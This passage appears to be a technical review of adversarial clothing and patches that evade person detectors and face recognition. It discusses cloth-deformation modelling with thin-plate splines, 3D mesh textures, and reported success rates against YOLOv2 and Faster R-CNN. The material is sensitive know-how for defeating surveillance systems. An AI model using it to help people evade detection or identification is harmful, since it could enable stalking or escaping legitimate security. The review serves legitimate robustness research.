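From directly in front, uniform scaling approximates the folds well. Each 5 cm of the picture contains about 6.6 cm of cloth, and shrinking the whole pattern to 0.76 of its width puts every point within about a millimetre of the right place. This approximation starts to fail when the camera moves to one side. From 30° off the perpendicular, the steepest parts of the slopes that face the camera appear at 0.93 of their true width, while the steepest parts of the slopes that face away, only 2.5 cm along the body, appear at 0.15. Beyond about 38°, the steepest parts of the far slopes start to disappear behind the crests. Rotating or scaling a flat picture cannot remove a strip from every fold.

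Real folds are less regular than this. They run diagonally from the armpit or bunch up at the waist, and they appear and disappear with each step. Describing one fold takes at least four numbers, for its position, direction, width and depth, so four folds take at least 16, twice as many as a perspective map has.

Folds also change the colours of the print. If direct light hits matt cloth from 30° to one side, the steepest parts of the slopes that tilt towards it receive 0.93 of its full strength, and the steepest parts of those that tilt away receive 0.15, by the same calculation as for the camera. This gives the print light and dark stripes, although indirect light softens them. The usual brightness changes in EOT apply equally to the whole pattern, so they cannot produce stripes.

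### Limbs, blur and distance

A walking person's arms swing in front of the printed pattern, and sitting down creases it and hides part of it. Xu and colleagues tested one shirt whose pattern they had optimised without modelling how cloth deforms. They filmed the wearer facing the camera from one or two metres away. The shirt hid him from YOLOv2 in 52% of frames while he ran on the spot, but in only 27% while he crouched and 26% while he sat. The camera angle and distance were the same each time, so the difference must come mostly from posture and its effect on the visible pattern.

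In *3D Invisible Cloak*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) measured how much of a print can be hidden before the attack fails. They stuck black rectangles of different sizes on a garment with a printed area of 29 by 43 cm. The garment still fooled YOLOv2 with 20% of the print covered but failed at 22% or more, even though the print had been optimised with random areas covered. A forearm 8 cm wide, held across the print, covers about 19% of it.

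Blur also varies over the body. Someone walking across the view at one metre per second moves 2 cm during a 1/50-second exposure, nearly half the width of the folds in the example above. A swinging hand or sleeve can move faster than the chest and leave a longer smear. Attackers can include blur in EOT, as Xu and colleagues did, but one blur setting for the whole person does not capture these differences.

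Distance removes detail from any pattern. If a person 170 cm tall takes up 200 pixels of the frame's height, each pixel spans 0.85 cm and a fold 5 cm wide covers about six pixels. At twice the distance, the fold covers three. In the still photographs that Xue and colleagues took outdoors, the average success rate of their best garment fell from 93% at three metres to 69% at four. Moving from three metres to two barely changed the rate outdoors but lowered it by nearly 12 percentage points indoors. Xue and colleagues attribute the better results at three metres to the photographs used in the optimisation, in which most people appear about as large as they would at that distance.

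*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* tested patches on cut-out figures, which do not fold, and the patches still tended to weaken as the camera moved away, with some unexplained spikes. A shirt's failure at ten metres is therefore not good evidence that the cloth caused it.

### Why distorted details matter to a detector

The early layers of a typical detector compare small squares of the image with filters learned in training. One filter may respond to edges in a certain direction and another to stripes with a certain spacing, and later layers combine these responses over larger areas. Suppose the optimisation produces stripes four pixels apart because they activate a filter that helps to suppress the "person" score. On the slope of a fold, the stripes may appear only 2.5 pixels apart, and the same filter may hardly respond even though the colours are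 still there.

Several experiments confirm that the exact arrangement matters. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) photographed people holding a poster optimised against YOLOv2, first upright and then upside down. The upside-down poster performed poorly, even though its colours and shapes were the same. They also pasted patches onto people digitally and measured average precision, which summarises a detector's accuracy over all confidence thresholds, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

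| Patch pasted onto each person | Average precision of YOLOv2 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 |
| Part of a painting by Seurat that resembles the optimised patch | 43.4 |
| Optimised against YOLOv2 | 10.7 |

The painting did little better than a grey rectangle. Xue and colleagues got a similar result with a picture of an orange teddy bear, which hid 9.38% of people in its original form and 84.81% after they optimised it.

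These comparisons show that a pattern depends on its details, but they don't show how much of a shirt's weakness comes from folds. Wu and colleagues investigated this with "paper dolls", printed photographs of people with paper patches laid on top. Although the dolls are flat, their patches did much worse than digital ones and only slightly better than full-size posters. They concluded that the imaging process, including pixelation, compression and processing in the camera, accounts for most of the difference between digital and physical results. Comparing a shirt in a video with the same pattern in a digital test therefore overstates the cloth's effect. The fair comparison is with the same pattern printed flat and filmed by the same camera.

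### Bent stickers and face masks

Some objects are more flexible than a rigid board but, unlike a loose shirt, bend in only a few ways. Attackers have handled these objects by adding a few parameters to the transformation family.

A clear example is a paper sticker on the front of a hat. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, used one to disrupt ArcFace, a face recognition model that scores how similar two faces are. They described the shape of the sticker in two steps. The first bends it onto the curved surface

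z = a · x²

where x is the distance from the middle, z is the depth and a sets how strongly the sticker curves. Their formula keeps the length of the sticker constant, as real paper does. The second step tilts the bent sticker backwards to match the slope of the hat. They estimated the curve and the tilt from a photograph of each person with a blank white sticker, then varied both values slightly during the optimisation.

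In tests on ten people facing the camera in even light, most of the stickers lowered the similarity between the wearer and an earlier photograph of them by more than 0.5, and only one left it above 0.2. A perfect match scores 1. The hat kept its shape, so two numbers and a little random variation were enough to describe it.

Other attacks on face recognition take the shape from the face itself:

- *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) reconstructs a 3D face from a photograph, bends the sticker to fit the curvature at the chosen spot without changing its length, and then rotates it.
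- For a patch on the nose, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes how attackers put a checkerboard in the same place and used its corners to fit a nonlinear map from the flat sticker to the photograph.
- *Adversarial Mask* (2021) lays a pattern on a fabric face mask. It reconstructs the face in 3D and uses a UV map, a flat image that says which colour goes on which point of a 3D surface.

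A nose hardly changes shape, and a mask follows the face fairly closely. The same approach is much harder to apply to a shirt, which hangs loosely and folds differently at every step.

Some attackers have added artificial creases to patterns for clothing. Guesmi and colleagues describe a version that picks a random point on the patch and a random direction, which together define a line. Points on the line move by a chosen distance in that direction, and other points move by the same distance multiplied by

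1 − (distance from the line)² / (width² + height²)

In a square patch with sides of 30 cm, a point 5 cm from the line moves 98.6% as far as a point on the line, and a point 15 cm away moves 87.5% as far. By this formula, one "crease" shifts nearly the whole patch together and bows it slightly. This does not resemble a row of folds 5 cm apart, so a family that includes this transformation may still lack realistic creases.

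### Would wider ranges be enough?

Instead of modeling cloth, an attacker could widen the ranges of the transformations. If the two halves of a print need scales of 0.96 and 0.50, the attacker could sample every scale from 0.4 to 1. This has some merit because filters respond to small areas, so if every small part of a pattern works at every scale, the whole pattern might survive a mixture of scales.

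Wider ranges do help with changes that affect the whole pattern, but they reduce a patch's peak performance. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020) optimised patches for 100 target labels over rotation ranges of different widths and tested each patch at all angles. Patches optimised over wider ranges had a higher average success rate but a lower peak. Fendley and colleagues suggest that neighbouring regions of a patch compete at particular angles, so the optimiser ends up with regions that work moderately well at many angles.

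Lennon and colleagues repeated the test with 15 target labels, divided into three groups by how easy each was to produce. The table gives success rates averaged over a full circle of rotations in the image plane. Attackers had full access to the classifier.

| Rotations used in the optimisation | Five easiest labels | Five middle labels | Five hardest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6% | 1% |
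| Up to 45° either way | 49% | 35% | 4% |
| Up to 90° either way | 65% | 50% | 2% |
| Up to 180° either way | 81% | 49% | 2% |

Patches optimised without rotation for the easier labels succeeded nearly every time when upright but lost their effect as soon as they turned. Patches optimised over all rotations for labels of medium difficulty succeeded about 40% to 80% of the time at any angle, but the final widening of the rotation range did not raise their average success rate.

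Turning a patch away from the camera sets a harder limit. In the same study, widening the range of such turns from zero to 60° raised the average for the easiest labels from 34% to 52%. But however wide the range, success dropped steeply at around 60° and was almost always zero by 70°. A flat patch turned by 70° appears at about a third of its width, which leaves too little of the pattern visible. In the fold example, with the camera 30° to the side, the steepest far slopes appear at 0.15 of their width, like flat patches turned by more than 80°. If the limit is similar for clothing, those strips contribute almost nothing and widening the range further won't help, so the rest of the print has to work without them.

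Wider ranges also don't cover cases where different parts of the print are distorted differently. EOT applies each sampled scale to the whole pattern. One sample may show the print at a scale of 0.96 and the next at 0.50, but no sample shows half the print at each scale or has strips missing from the middle. The optimiser therefore gets no gradient towards patterns that survive such a mixture, though a pattern may survive it by chance.

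Patterns optimised without modelling cloth deformation sometimes still work on clothing. Xue and colleagues optimised a pattern with only random scaling, rotation, brightness and noise, then printed it on clothing. In ten videos of moving people, it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 76% of cases indoors and 77% outdoors. Wu and colleagues also left out cloth deformation when optimising the patterns for their best sweatshirts, which succeeded against YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs.

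Success also depends on more than the transformation family. When Xue and colleagues printed Thys and colleagues' 2019 patch on clothing, it succeeded in only 17% of photographs, even though Thys and colleagues had used the same kinds of transformation. The starting image and other details of the optimisation must explain much of that gap.

Xue and colleagues did test whether richer transformations helped, using photographs taken at three metres and an angle of 15°:

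| Added to the ordinary transformations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% |
| Body curvature | 92.5% |
| Wrinkles | 94% |
| Covered areas | 96% |
| Tilting the patch | 97% |
| All four | 97.5% |

They took 100 photographs per garment, so the smallest gain could be due to chance. Conditions were also easy, with a large print close to the camera and nearly facing it, which left little room for improvement. The people in their videos wore only garments made with the ordinary transformations, so the study does not show how much the additions help when someone walks.

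### The fault lies in the family

EOT averages over a family of transformations that the attacker chooses. As Athalye and colleagues define it, the family can include any transformation that the attacker can sample and pass gradients back through, such as rotating a flat picture or rendering a person in a wrinkled shirt. If the family contains only transformations of flat pictures, the optimiser will find a pattern that works well on flat pictures, whether or not it also works on a wrinkled shirt.

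Later attacks on moving people still average over a family of transformations, but they use a different family. Xu and colleagues added cloth deformation to the average and found that their shirts worked more often both digitally and on people. This is the most direct evidence, because the versions they compared differed only in whether the family included the deformation. Li and colleagues argue that flat transformations suit mainly flat objects and that fixed 3D models suit rigid ones, so they average over body poses, aiming to hide people in poses that the optimisation has not used. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) averages over simulated walks in which the cloth's stiffness and weight, the light and the camera position all vary.

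A better family still cannot help when the print is out of sight, a weakness that *AdvTiles* (2026) points out in small patches.

Enlarging the family of transformations can also weaken the pattern. When Wu and colleagues added random cloth-like warps to their optimisation, the resulting pattern did worse, and they suspect that the warps made the optimisation too difficult. Each unrealistic deformation in the family makes the pattern less effective under realistic ones. The attacker therefore needs measurements or a simulation of how cloth deforms on a moving body.

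## Does adding a model of cloth deformation repair the method?

Xu and colleagues measured how a shirt deforms on a moving person and added these deformations to the transformations that EOT samples. The resulting shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames, compared with 37% for a shirt optimised without them. Modelling the cloth therefore helped, but the attack still failed in 43% of frames. The study used two old detectors, Faster R-CNN from 2015 and YOLOv2 from 2017, so its success rates are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on current ones.

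### Measuring the cloth

Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people moving in it. Camera calibration software can find the corners where the squares meet, and this checkerboard had 128 of them in an 8 by 16 grid. Each corner is a fixed point on the cloth, so its positions in two frames show how that part of the cloth has moved.

Some of this movement happens because the person walks closer or turns. To remove it, the researchers marked the four corners of the printed area by hand in each frame and computed the perspective map from one frame to the other. After this alignment, the remaining movement is mostly bending and stretching. The software usually found all 128 checkerboard corners but sometimes missed a few, so it paired each corner in one frame with the nearest corner in the other and dropped pairs that were too far apart.

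The main text of Xu and colleagues' *Adversarial T-shirt* describes a training set of 40 videos with 2,003 frames. According to the supplement, only 30 of those videos, with 1,469 frames, were used for the optimisation, and the other ten were for digital tests. Another 24 videos, with 928 frames, were used to test the printed shirts.

### From 128 points to the whole pattern

A thin-plate spline (TPS) extends the measured movement of the control points to all the cloth between them. It is named after the smooth shape that a thin metal plate takes when someone holds it at different heights in a few places. For a point (x, y) of the pattern, the horizontal displacement is

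Δ(x, y) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

where the sum runs over all control points and rᵢ is the distance from (x, y) to control point i. A second formula of the same form, with its own coefficients, gives the vertical displacement.

The terms with a₀, a₁ and a₂ are the affine part. Without the sum, the two formulas would give the six-number affine map described earlier. The sum adds the warping. Each control point distorts the pattern smoothly around itself, and its weight cᵢ sets the strength and direction of the distortion.

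To fit the coefficients to a pair of frames, the software solves a system of linear equations:

Kc + Pa = d
Pᵀc = 0

Here d lists the measured displacements of the control points in one direction. K contains the value of U for the distance between each pair of control points, and each row of P contains 1, x and y for one control point. The first line makes the formula reproduce every measured displacement. The second line makes the weights cᵢ sum to zero, and also makes them sum to zero when each is multiplied by its point's x or y position. This prevents the warping part from duplicating the affine part. With 128 control points, each direction has 131 equations in 131 unknowns, which a computer solves in one step. A perspective map has eight numbers in total.

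A small case shows how the spline fills the gaps. Suppose there are only five control points, at the corners and the centre of a square with sides of 10 cm. The cloth at the centre moves 1 cm to the right and the corners stay where they are. Solving the equations gives these displacements:

| Point on the cloth | Movement to the right |
|---|---|
| Centre of the square | 1.00 cm |
| Halfway from the centre to the middle of a side | 0.76 cm |
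| Middle of a side | 0.37 cm |
| Corner | 0 cm |
| 5 cm beyond the middle of a side | −0.27 cm |

A vertical line through the centre now bows to the right, which no affine or perspective map can produce. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras*, a news report on the shirt, describes the thin-plate spline (TPS) as preserving straight lines, but only its affine part does. The last row of the table is extrapolated, since no control point lies that far out.

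The spline also misses any detail finer than the grid of control points. If the checkerboard's squares were 3 cm wide, folds repeating every 5 cm would have crests and troughs between the corners, and the spline would partly smooth them away.

### The warp inside the average

A fitted warp has the same form, Ax + b, as the rotations of Athalye and colleagues, so EOT can include it without any change to the principle. Xu and colleagues combined it with the usual transformations to produce each training image:

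x′ = t_env(A + t(B − C + t_color(M ∘ t_TPS(δ + μv))))

The formula is easiest to follow from the inside out:

1. Add a little random noise, μv, to the pattern δ.
2. Warp the result with one of the measured deformations, t_TPS, and use the mask M to place it on the shirt.
3. Convert its colours with t_color, a formula fitted to photographs of colours printed on a shirt.
4. Insert it into B − C, the picture of the person with the old shirt area cut out.
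5. Apply the usual random changes of scale, brightness, contrast and blur, t, to the whole person.
6. Add the background A and vary the brightness of the entire frame with t_env.

The optimisation then solves

minimise (1/N) Σ E[f(x′)] + λ · g(δ)

where the sum runs over N training frames and E averages over the random transformations. The attack loss f is the highest "person" score among the boxes that overlap the wearer sufficiently. Scores below a certain floor count as equal to the floor, so the optimiser spends no effort on boxes it has already suppressed. The term g is the usual smoothness penalty, and λ sets its weight.

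Leaving out t_TPS and keeping everything else gives the pattern "without TPS" in the comparisons below.

### Results on printed shirts

Xu and colleagues printed three patterns of the same size on white shirts of the same style. They made two with their own method, one with TPS and one without. For the third, they used their own training videos to rerun the method behind Thys and colleagues' cardboard patch. In the test videos, two or three people walked side by side or at different distances from the camera, and one of them wore a test shirt. The table gives each pattern's attack success rate (ASR) against the detector it was meant to fool.

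| Detector | Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 2019 patch | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| YOLOv2 | Without TPS | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| YOLOv2 | With TPS | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2019 patch | 15% | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| Faster R-CNN | Without TPS | 27% | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| Faster R-CNN | With TPS | 50% | 42% | 48% | 47% |

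At the confidence threshold of 0.7, both detectors found more than 97% of people in ordinary clothes, so normal detector errors explain very few of the misses. But that threshold is high, and a lower one would probably have reduced the success rates. The 928 test frames also come from only 24 videos, and neighbouring frames look much alike, so they provide less evidence than 928 independent frames would.

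TPS helped in all six comparisons. On YOLOv2, it added 25 percentage points both indoors and in new places with new people, but only 11 outdoors. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower rate outdoors to greater variation in light. The result for new places and people is the most useful of the three because it shows that the pattern did not depend on the bodies and rooms in the training videos.

### Where the other half of the gain came from

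In their abstract, Xu and colleagues compare the 57% for their shirt with the 18% for the 2019 patch, a difference of 39 percentage points. TPS accounts for 20 of these. The other 19 are the difference between the 2019 patch and the new pattern without TPS, neither of which includes a model of cloth. On Faster R-CNN, TPS accounts for 21 of the 33 points gained.

The training videos and the size of the print cannot explain the remaining 19 points, because they were the same for both patterns. Several other things differed:

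- **Placement.** Thys and colleagues positioned the patch by the detector's box, whereas Xu and colleagues followed the actual shirt from frame to frame and matched its perspective.
- **Colour.** The 2019 method penalises colours that a printer reproduces badly, whereas the new one predicts how each colour will look on the cloth.
- **Random changes.** Xu and colleagues included blur and scaled the image by anything from half to double its size.
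- **Loss and tuning.** The two methods lower different scores, and Xu and colleagues tuned the smoothness penalty for their shirt.

No experiment in the study tested these differences separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. In the digital tests, the success rates on YOLOv2 were 24% for the 2019 patch, 48% for the new pattern without TPS and 74% with it. Switching from the 2019 patch to the new pattern added 24 points even without printing, so better colours are unlikely to explain most of the improvement from that change. Placement seems more plausible to me, because a pattern optimised in the wrong position loses much of its effect.

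Changing only the strength of the smoothness penalty affected the success rate. With the weakest of three settings, the pattern with TPS succeeded in 82% of digital frames but only 51% of frames with the printed shirt. The middle setting gave 74% and 57%, and the strongest gave 69% and 55%. A weaker penalty allows sharper detail, which helps in digital frames but may not be captured by a camera. Xu and colleagues chose the middle setting partly because it did best on the printed shirt, so a fresh test might give a figure slightly below 57%.

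### A second detector

TPS did not help patterns transfer to a different detector. In digital tests, patterns optimised against Faster R-CNN succeeded in 13% of frames on YOLOv2, both with and without TPS. Patterns optimised against YOLOv2 succeeded in 10% of frames on Faster R-CNN with TPS and 11% without.

Xu and colleagues therefore also optimised a pattern against both detectors at once. The simple way is to minimise the average of the two losses, but the optimiser can then do well on the easier detector and neglect the other. Their alternative gives each detector a weight and solves

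minimise over δ, maximise over w: w₁φ₁(δ) + w₂φ₂(δ) − (γ/2) · ‖w − (½, ½)‖² + λ · g(δ)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the average losses on the two detectors and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The maximisation shifts weight towards whichever detector the pattern fools less, and the term with γ keeps the weights from straying too far from one half each. With TPS, plain averaging gave digital success rates of 60% on YOLOv2 and 32% on Faster R-CNN. The weighted version gave 53% and 47%, so it gained 15 points on the harder detector and lost seven on the easier one. The attacker still needs full access to both.

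### Poses, places and distance

If TPS works because it models bending cloth, it should help most when the cloth bends a lot but stays in view. Xu and colleagues tested this against YOLOv2 with five people who had not appeared in the earlier videos.

| Pose or place | Without TPS | With TPS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 27% | 53% | 26 |
| Running on the spot | 52% | 63% | 11 |
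| Sitting | 26% | 32% | 6 |
| Car park | 53% | 65% | 12 |
| Office | 69% | 73% | 4 |
| Crossroads | 51% | 54% | 3 |

The poses mostly fit this expectation. Crouching creases the shirt, and TPS nearly doubled the success rate in that pose. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result for sitting to how much of the pattern the posture hides, and a warp cannot restore the hidden part. They also had wearers cover part of the print with a hand, and both patterns could fail when the hand covered enough.

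The results from the three places are harder to interpret because the shirt without TPS succeeded in 69% of frames in this office but only 39% of the indoor frames in the main test. That 30-point difference is larger than any gain from TPS in the table, so the details of a scene can matter more than the cloth model.

The shirt with TPS did better than the one without at every angle and distance tested, but it had the same limits. Its performance dropped sharply at 30°, as described earlier, and it worked well only up to about four metres. Beyond seven metres, the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly. Many surveillance cameras film people from above and from further away than that.

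### Random warps made another shirt worse

Wu and colleagues also used TPS but found that it did not help on clothing. Their preprint appeared in October 2019, the same month as Xu and colleagues' preprint. They added random TPS warps to the optimisation to imitate crumpled fabric, printed the resulting pattern on a sweatshirt and compared it with sweatshirts whose patterns they had optimised without the warps. The TPS pattern performed worse on sweatshirts, on flat posters and in digital tests.

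The clothing test covered eight shirts at ten locations. At each location, the wearer was photographed from the front and the back at two distances, for a total of 40 photographs per shirt. With so few photographs, a small difference between two shirts could be chance, but the agreement between sweatshirts, posters and digital tests makes the negative result more credible. A pattern that gives up some strength to tolerate folds should do worse on posters and digital images, which do not fold. It should have recovered that loss on a sweatshirt but did not.

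Wu and colleagues blame the difficulty of the optimisation, but two differences between the studies may also explain why Xu and colleagues had more success. First, Xu and colleagues took their warps from footage of a real shirt, so every warp in the average resembled a shape that cloth had actually taken. Random warps include many shapes that a shirt on a body never takes. Second, Xu and colleagues had an easier optimisation task. They used 30 short videos, some of them from the same kinds of places as the tests, whereas Wu and colleagues wanted one pattern to work on 10,000 varied photographs of people. The narrower task may have left the pattern more room to adapt to folds.

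Wu and colleagues did not model cloth, yet their best sweatshirts succeeded about half the time, compared with 37% for Xu and colleagues' shirt. The results are not comparable, because Wu's team used still photographs, Xu's used video of people walking, and the two set their thresholds differently. But the figures again suggest that TPS was only one of several choices that mattered.

*DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the artificial creases described earlier, reports a similar loss of attack strength for a different kind of patch, made by a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a natural-looking picture. The optimiser can change only that list, so it has much less freedom than one that can set every pixel. Adding noise, rotation and creases weakened the attack, raising the detector's average precision from 13% to 22% when the list could vary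 widely and from 23% to 30% when it could not. Part of the rise may only reflect harder test images, if the team evaluated each patch under the transformations used to make it. Even so, the result fits Wu and colleagues' explanation, because an optimiser with little freedom is less able to accommodate extra transformations.

### Deformation without bending

A month before these two preprints, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) proposed a simpler answer in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*. They placed patterns that resemble natural pictures on up to eight areas of a person's clothes and accessories, aiming to make Faster R-CNN label the person as a dog or a bird.

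To imitate deformation, they applied a second set of random changes to the pattern alone, in addition to the usual changes to the whole image. These cropped the pattern to between 70% and 100% of its size, shifted it by up to 4%, rescaled it by up to 5% and distorted it slightly with an affine map. None of these changes bends the pattern, because they all treat it as a flat picture.

Even so, they made a large difference. Huang and colleagues tested them on computer-generated people in 20 virtual scenes, each with 18 cameras and three light levels. The table gives the share of images in which one version of Faster R-CNN still labelled the figure a person, at a threshold of 0.5.

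| Pose | Changes to the whole image only | With changes to the pattern as well |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 66% | 7% |
| Walking | 33% | 4% |
| Sitting | 76% | 46% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the added changes mimic deformation effectively, but their results point to another explanation. The gain was largest for the standing figure, at 59 points, although standing deforms clothes the least. Cropping and shifting the pattern during training makes it work when part of it is missing or slightly out of place, which happens in every pose. This may explain the gain, as well as some of the 19 points that Xu and colleagues gained without TPS.

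Huang and colleagues then put the patterns on volunteers, who walked towards a camera while changing posture. The detector labelled them as people in 865 of 3,693 frames (23%), so the attack succeeded in about 77%, well above the 47% that Xu and colleagues reached against Faster R-CNN with TPS. But the patterns also covered far more of the body. In photographs of a standing volunteer, the detector found the person 67% of the time with three patterned areas and 17% with eight. The extra coverage probably matters more here than the added transformations, but the volunteers did not wear patterns made without them, so the study offers no direct comparison on real clothes.

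TPS has since become a routine part of attacks on clothing. *DePatch* (2024) treats it as a standard step alongside EOT, and Zhang and colleagues describe the same combination in their 2025 study of adversarial clothes. Later designs have often been compared with the T-shirt. None of the three 2019 studies compared measured warps with random ones on the same shirt, so it is still unclear how much of the 20-point gain came from measuring real cloth.

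### What a warped picture leaves out

A thin-plate spline gives every point of a flat pattern a new position and leaves it visible there, so it cannot represent one layer of cloth lying in front of another. When a real fold covers a strip of the print, a smooth warp can at best squeeze the strip into a narrow band. The spline also changes only positions, so it does not produce the light and dark stripes that folds cause.

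The measurement method also introduces bias. The software can use only the checkerboard corners it detects, and it misses those hidden by an arm or a deep fold. The warps are therefore least accurate for the severe deformations that most often defeat the attack.

The measured warps describe only one shirt, on the people who wore it, in the postures they took while filming. A looser shirt hangs differently, and someone bending to tie a shoe may deform the cloth in ways that no training frame shows. To cover these cases by measurement, the attacker would have to film more garments, bodies and postures, and mark four corners by hand in every frame.

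The warp model does not cover the sides and back of the shirt. The checkerboard provided control points only on the printed area facing the camera, and the small example above shows how unreliable the spline becomes a few centimetres beyond its last control point. An attacker can also print on the back, as Wu and colleagues did, but a warp fitted to the front does not describe how the front passes out of view and the back comes into view as the person turns. Describing that requires a three-dimensional surface model of the whole garment.

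## Does simulating bodies and garments in 3D solve the pose problem?

Simulation solves much of the pose problem, as long as the wearer's body and movements resemble the simulated ones. In the clearest comparison, a pattern optimised on simulated people in one fixed pose hid them in about a quarter of test images showing other poses, while the same kind of pattern optimised over varied poses hid them in more than four fifths. But the test images were also simulated, and part of the improvement since the 2019 T-shirt came from covering more of the body.

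### A texture that works in any crop

Researchers first extended adversarial patterns from a chest patch to a whole garment without using a 3D model. When someone in a patterned shirt turns, the camera sees only a strip of the patch, which has little effect by itself. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) call this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. Printing copies of the patch all over the garment keeps some of the pattern in view. But the camera may then see the right half of one copy beside the left half of the next, a combination the optimisation never tested.

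They measured the loss by digitally pasting patterns onto images of pedestrians and running YOLOv2. As in the tests of the 2019 patch, they treated the detector's own output on the unaltered images as correct, so YOLOv2's average precision starts at 1.

| Pattern pasted onto each person | Average precision of YOLOv2 |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 0.963 |
| 2019 patch, whole | 0.352 |
| 2019 patch, repeated and cropped at random | 0.827 |
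| AdvTexture, cropped at random | 0.362 |

A random crop of AdvTexture, their own design, was almost as effective as the whole 2019 patch. They made AdvTexture in two stages. First, they trained a generator network built only from layers that apply the same small filters at every position, so every region of its output has the same statistical properties. If small crops fool the detector on average, crops from a much larger piece of cloth do too.

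In the second stage, they froze the generator and searched for the input that produces the strongest pattern. The input was a small block of numbers that repeats in both directions. During the search, they treated opposite edges of the block as joined. If the block has columns A, B, C and D, a crop can run C, D, A, B, so the optimisation also covers the places where copies meet. Optimising the pixels of a repeating block without the generator gave an average precision of 0.664, so repetition alone does not explain the result.

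Hu, Huang and colleagues decided against a 3D model because they thought renderers could not reproduce the natural deformation of clothes. Instead, they used the usual random transformations and random TPS warps, and had a tailor make a T-shirt, a skirt and a dress from the printed cloth. Three people turned slowly on the spot, two metres from a camera. Averaged over nine confidence thresholds, the attack success rate against YOLOv2 was 89% for the dress, 77% for the T-shirt and 29% for the skirt, compared with 9% for clothing in random colours. Hu, Huang and colleagues attribute these differences to larger garments showing the camera more of the texture.

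The T-shirt hid its wearers almost every time from the front and the back, but less often from the side, where less cloth is visible. Its success rate fell from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at seven metres. The paper concludes that the clothes work when the wearer changes posture, but in the measured tests people only turned round.

### Camouflage on a 3D mesh

A year later, several of the same researchers switched to a 3D model. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) optimised a camouflage texture for a T-shirt and trousers on a simulated person. They named the method AdvCaT, but some later papers call it AdvCamou.

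The simulated clothes are a mesh, a surface made of many small triangles. Each corner of a triangle has a position in space and a second position on the UV map, the flat image that holds the colours. To colour one pixel, the renderer follows the line of sight from the camera to the first triangle it meets and expresses the meeting point as a weighted mix of the triangle's three corners. The same weights give the matching point on the UV map. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the corners lie at (10, 10), (20, 10) and (10, 30) on the map, the pixel takes its colour from

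0.5 · (10, 10) + 0.3 · (20, 10) + 0.2 · (10, 30) = (13, 14)

A differentiable renderer also passes the gradient back from the pixel to that point of the map, as in the experiments with the printed turtle. Because the renderer uses only the first surface on each line of sight, it leaves out cloth that is behind an arm or on the far side of the body, which warping a flat picture cannot do.

The UV map of a garment looks like a sewing pattern, with separate flat pieces for the front, back and sleeves. Distances on each piece match distances on the cloth, so a tailor can print the pieces and sew them together. This layout makes shifting cloth hard to simulate, because edges that meet at a seam may be far apart on the map. When Hu, Chu and colleagues distorted the map slightly, colours from the back of the shirt appeared on the sleeves.

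Hu, Chu and colleagues solved this with a second map on which the edges of neighbouring pieces meet. They made it by gradually pulling matching edges together while a spring-like force kept the triangles close to their original shapes. For each pixel, the software finds its point on the joined map, moves that point with a random TPS warp, and looks up the colour at the corresponding place on the sewing pattern. This imitates cloth sliding and stretching over the body. A second TPS warp, in three dimensions, changes the shape of the clothed figure by moving the corners of the mesh. In digital tests with strong deformation, the warps on the joined map helped more than the three-dimensional ones.

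The AdvCaT texture imitates the blocky camouflage sold on ordinary clothes, and the optimisation adjusts where each colour goes. When 93 people rated pictures of T-shirts for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 7, AdvCaT scored 4.89 and ordinary camouflage 5.05. Five other adversarial patterns scored between 1.69 and 2.54.

The mesh warps made the attack much more effective on real clothes. An outfit with a texture optimised using them fooled Faster R-CNN in 86% of frames, compared with 19% for one optimised without them. Random camouflage never fooled the detector. Each figure comes from 192 frames in six videos, so the difference between 86% and 19% is far too large to be chance.

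This result also bears on the 2019 studies' disagreement about cloth warps. Random warps weakened Wu and colleagues' sweatshirts, but AdvCaT also used random warps and got a better result, so footage of real cloth is not essential. One likely reason is that AdvCaT's warps moved the pattern along the surface of a garment that already had a realistic shape. AdvCaT's optimisation task was also easier than Wu and colleagues', with simulated figures in front of only 376 backgrounds.

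AdvCaT's test used a stricter criterion for success than AdvTexture's. A confident person box counted as a detection if its IoU with the person exceeded 0.1, rather than the 0.5 required in many earlier studies, so more boxes around only part of a person counted. In a digital test against Faster R-CNN, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 cut AdvTexture's attack success rate from almost 100% to 22% but left AdvCaT's at 99%.

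The physical test provided little evidence about pose, however, because the three actors, all between 175 and 178 cm tall, turned slowly in a circle three metres from the camera.

### A simulated person who can move

AdvCaT's warps crumple the clothes and change the figure slightly, but they don't simulate someone crouching or lifting an arm. UV-Attack, by Li and colleagues, uses a model of the person that can take new poses.

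The method relies on SMPL, a standard body model that turns a short list of numbers into a human shape. The pose takes 72 numbers, three for the rotation of each of 24 joints, counting the whole body's orientation as one joint. A few more numbers set the person's build. Changing the numbers for an elbow bends the arm and moves the surface around the joint with it.

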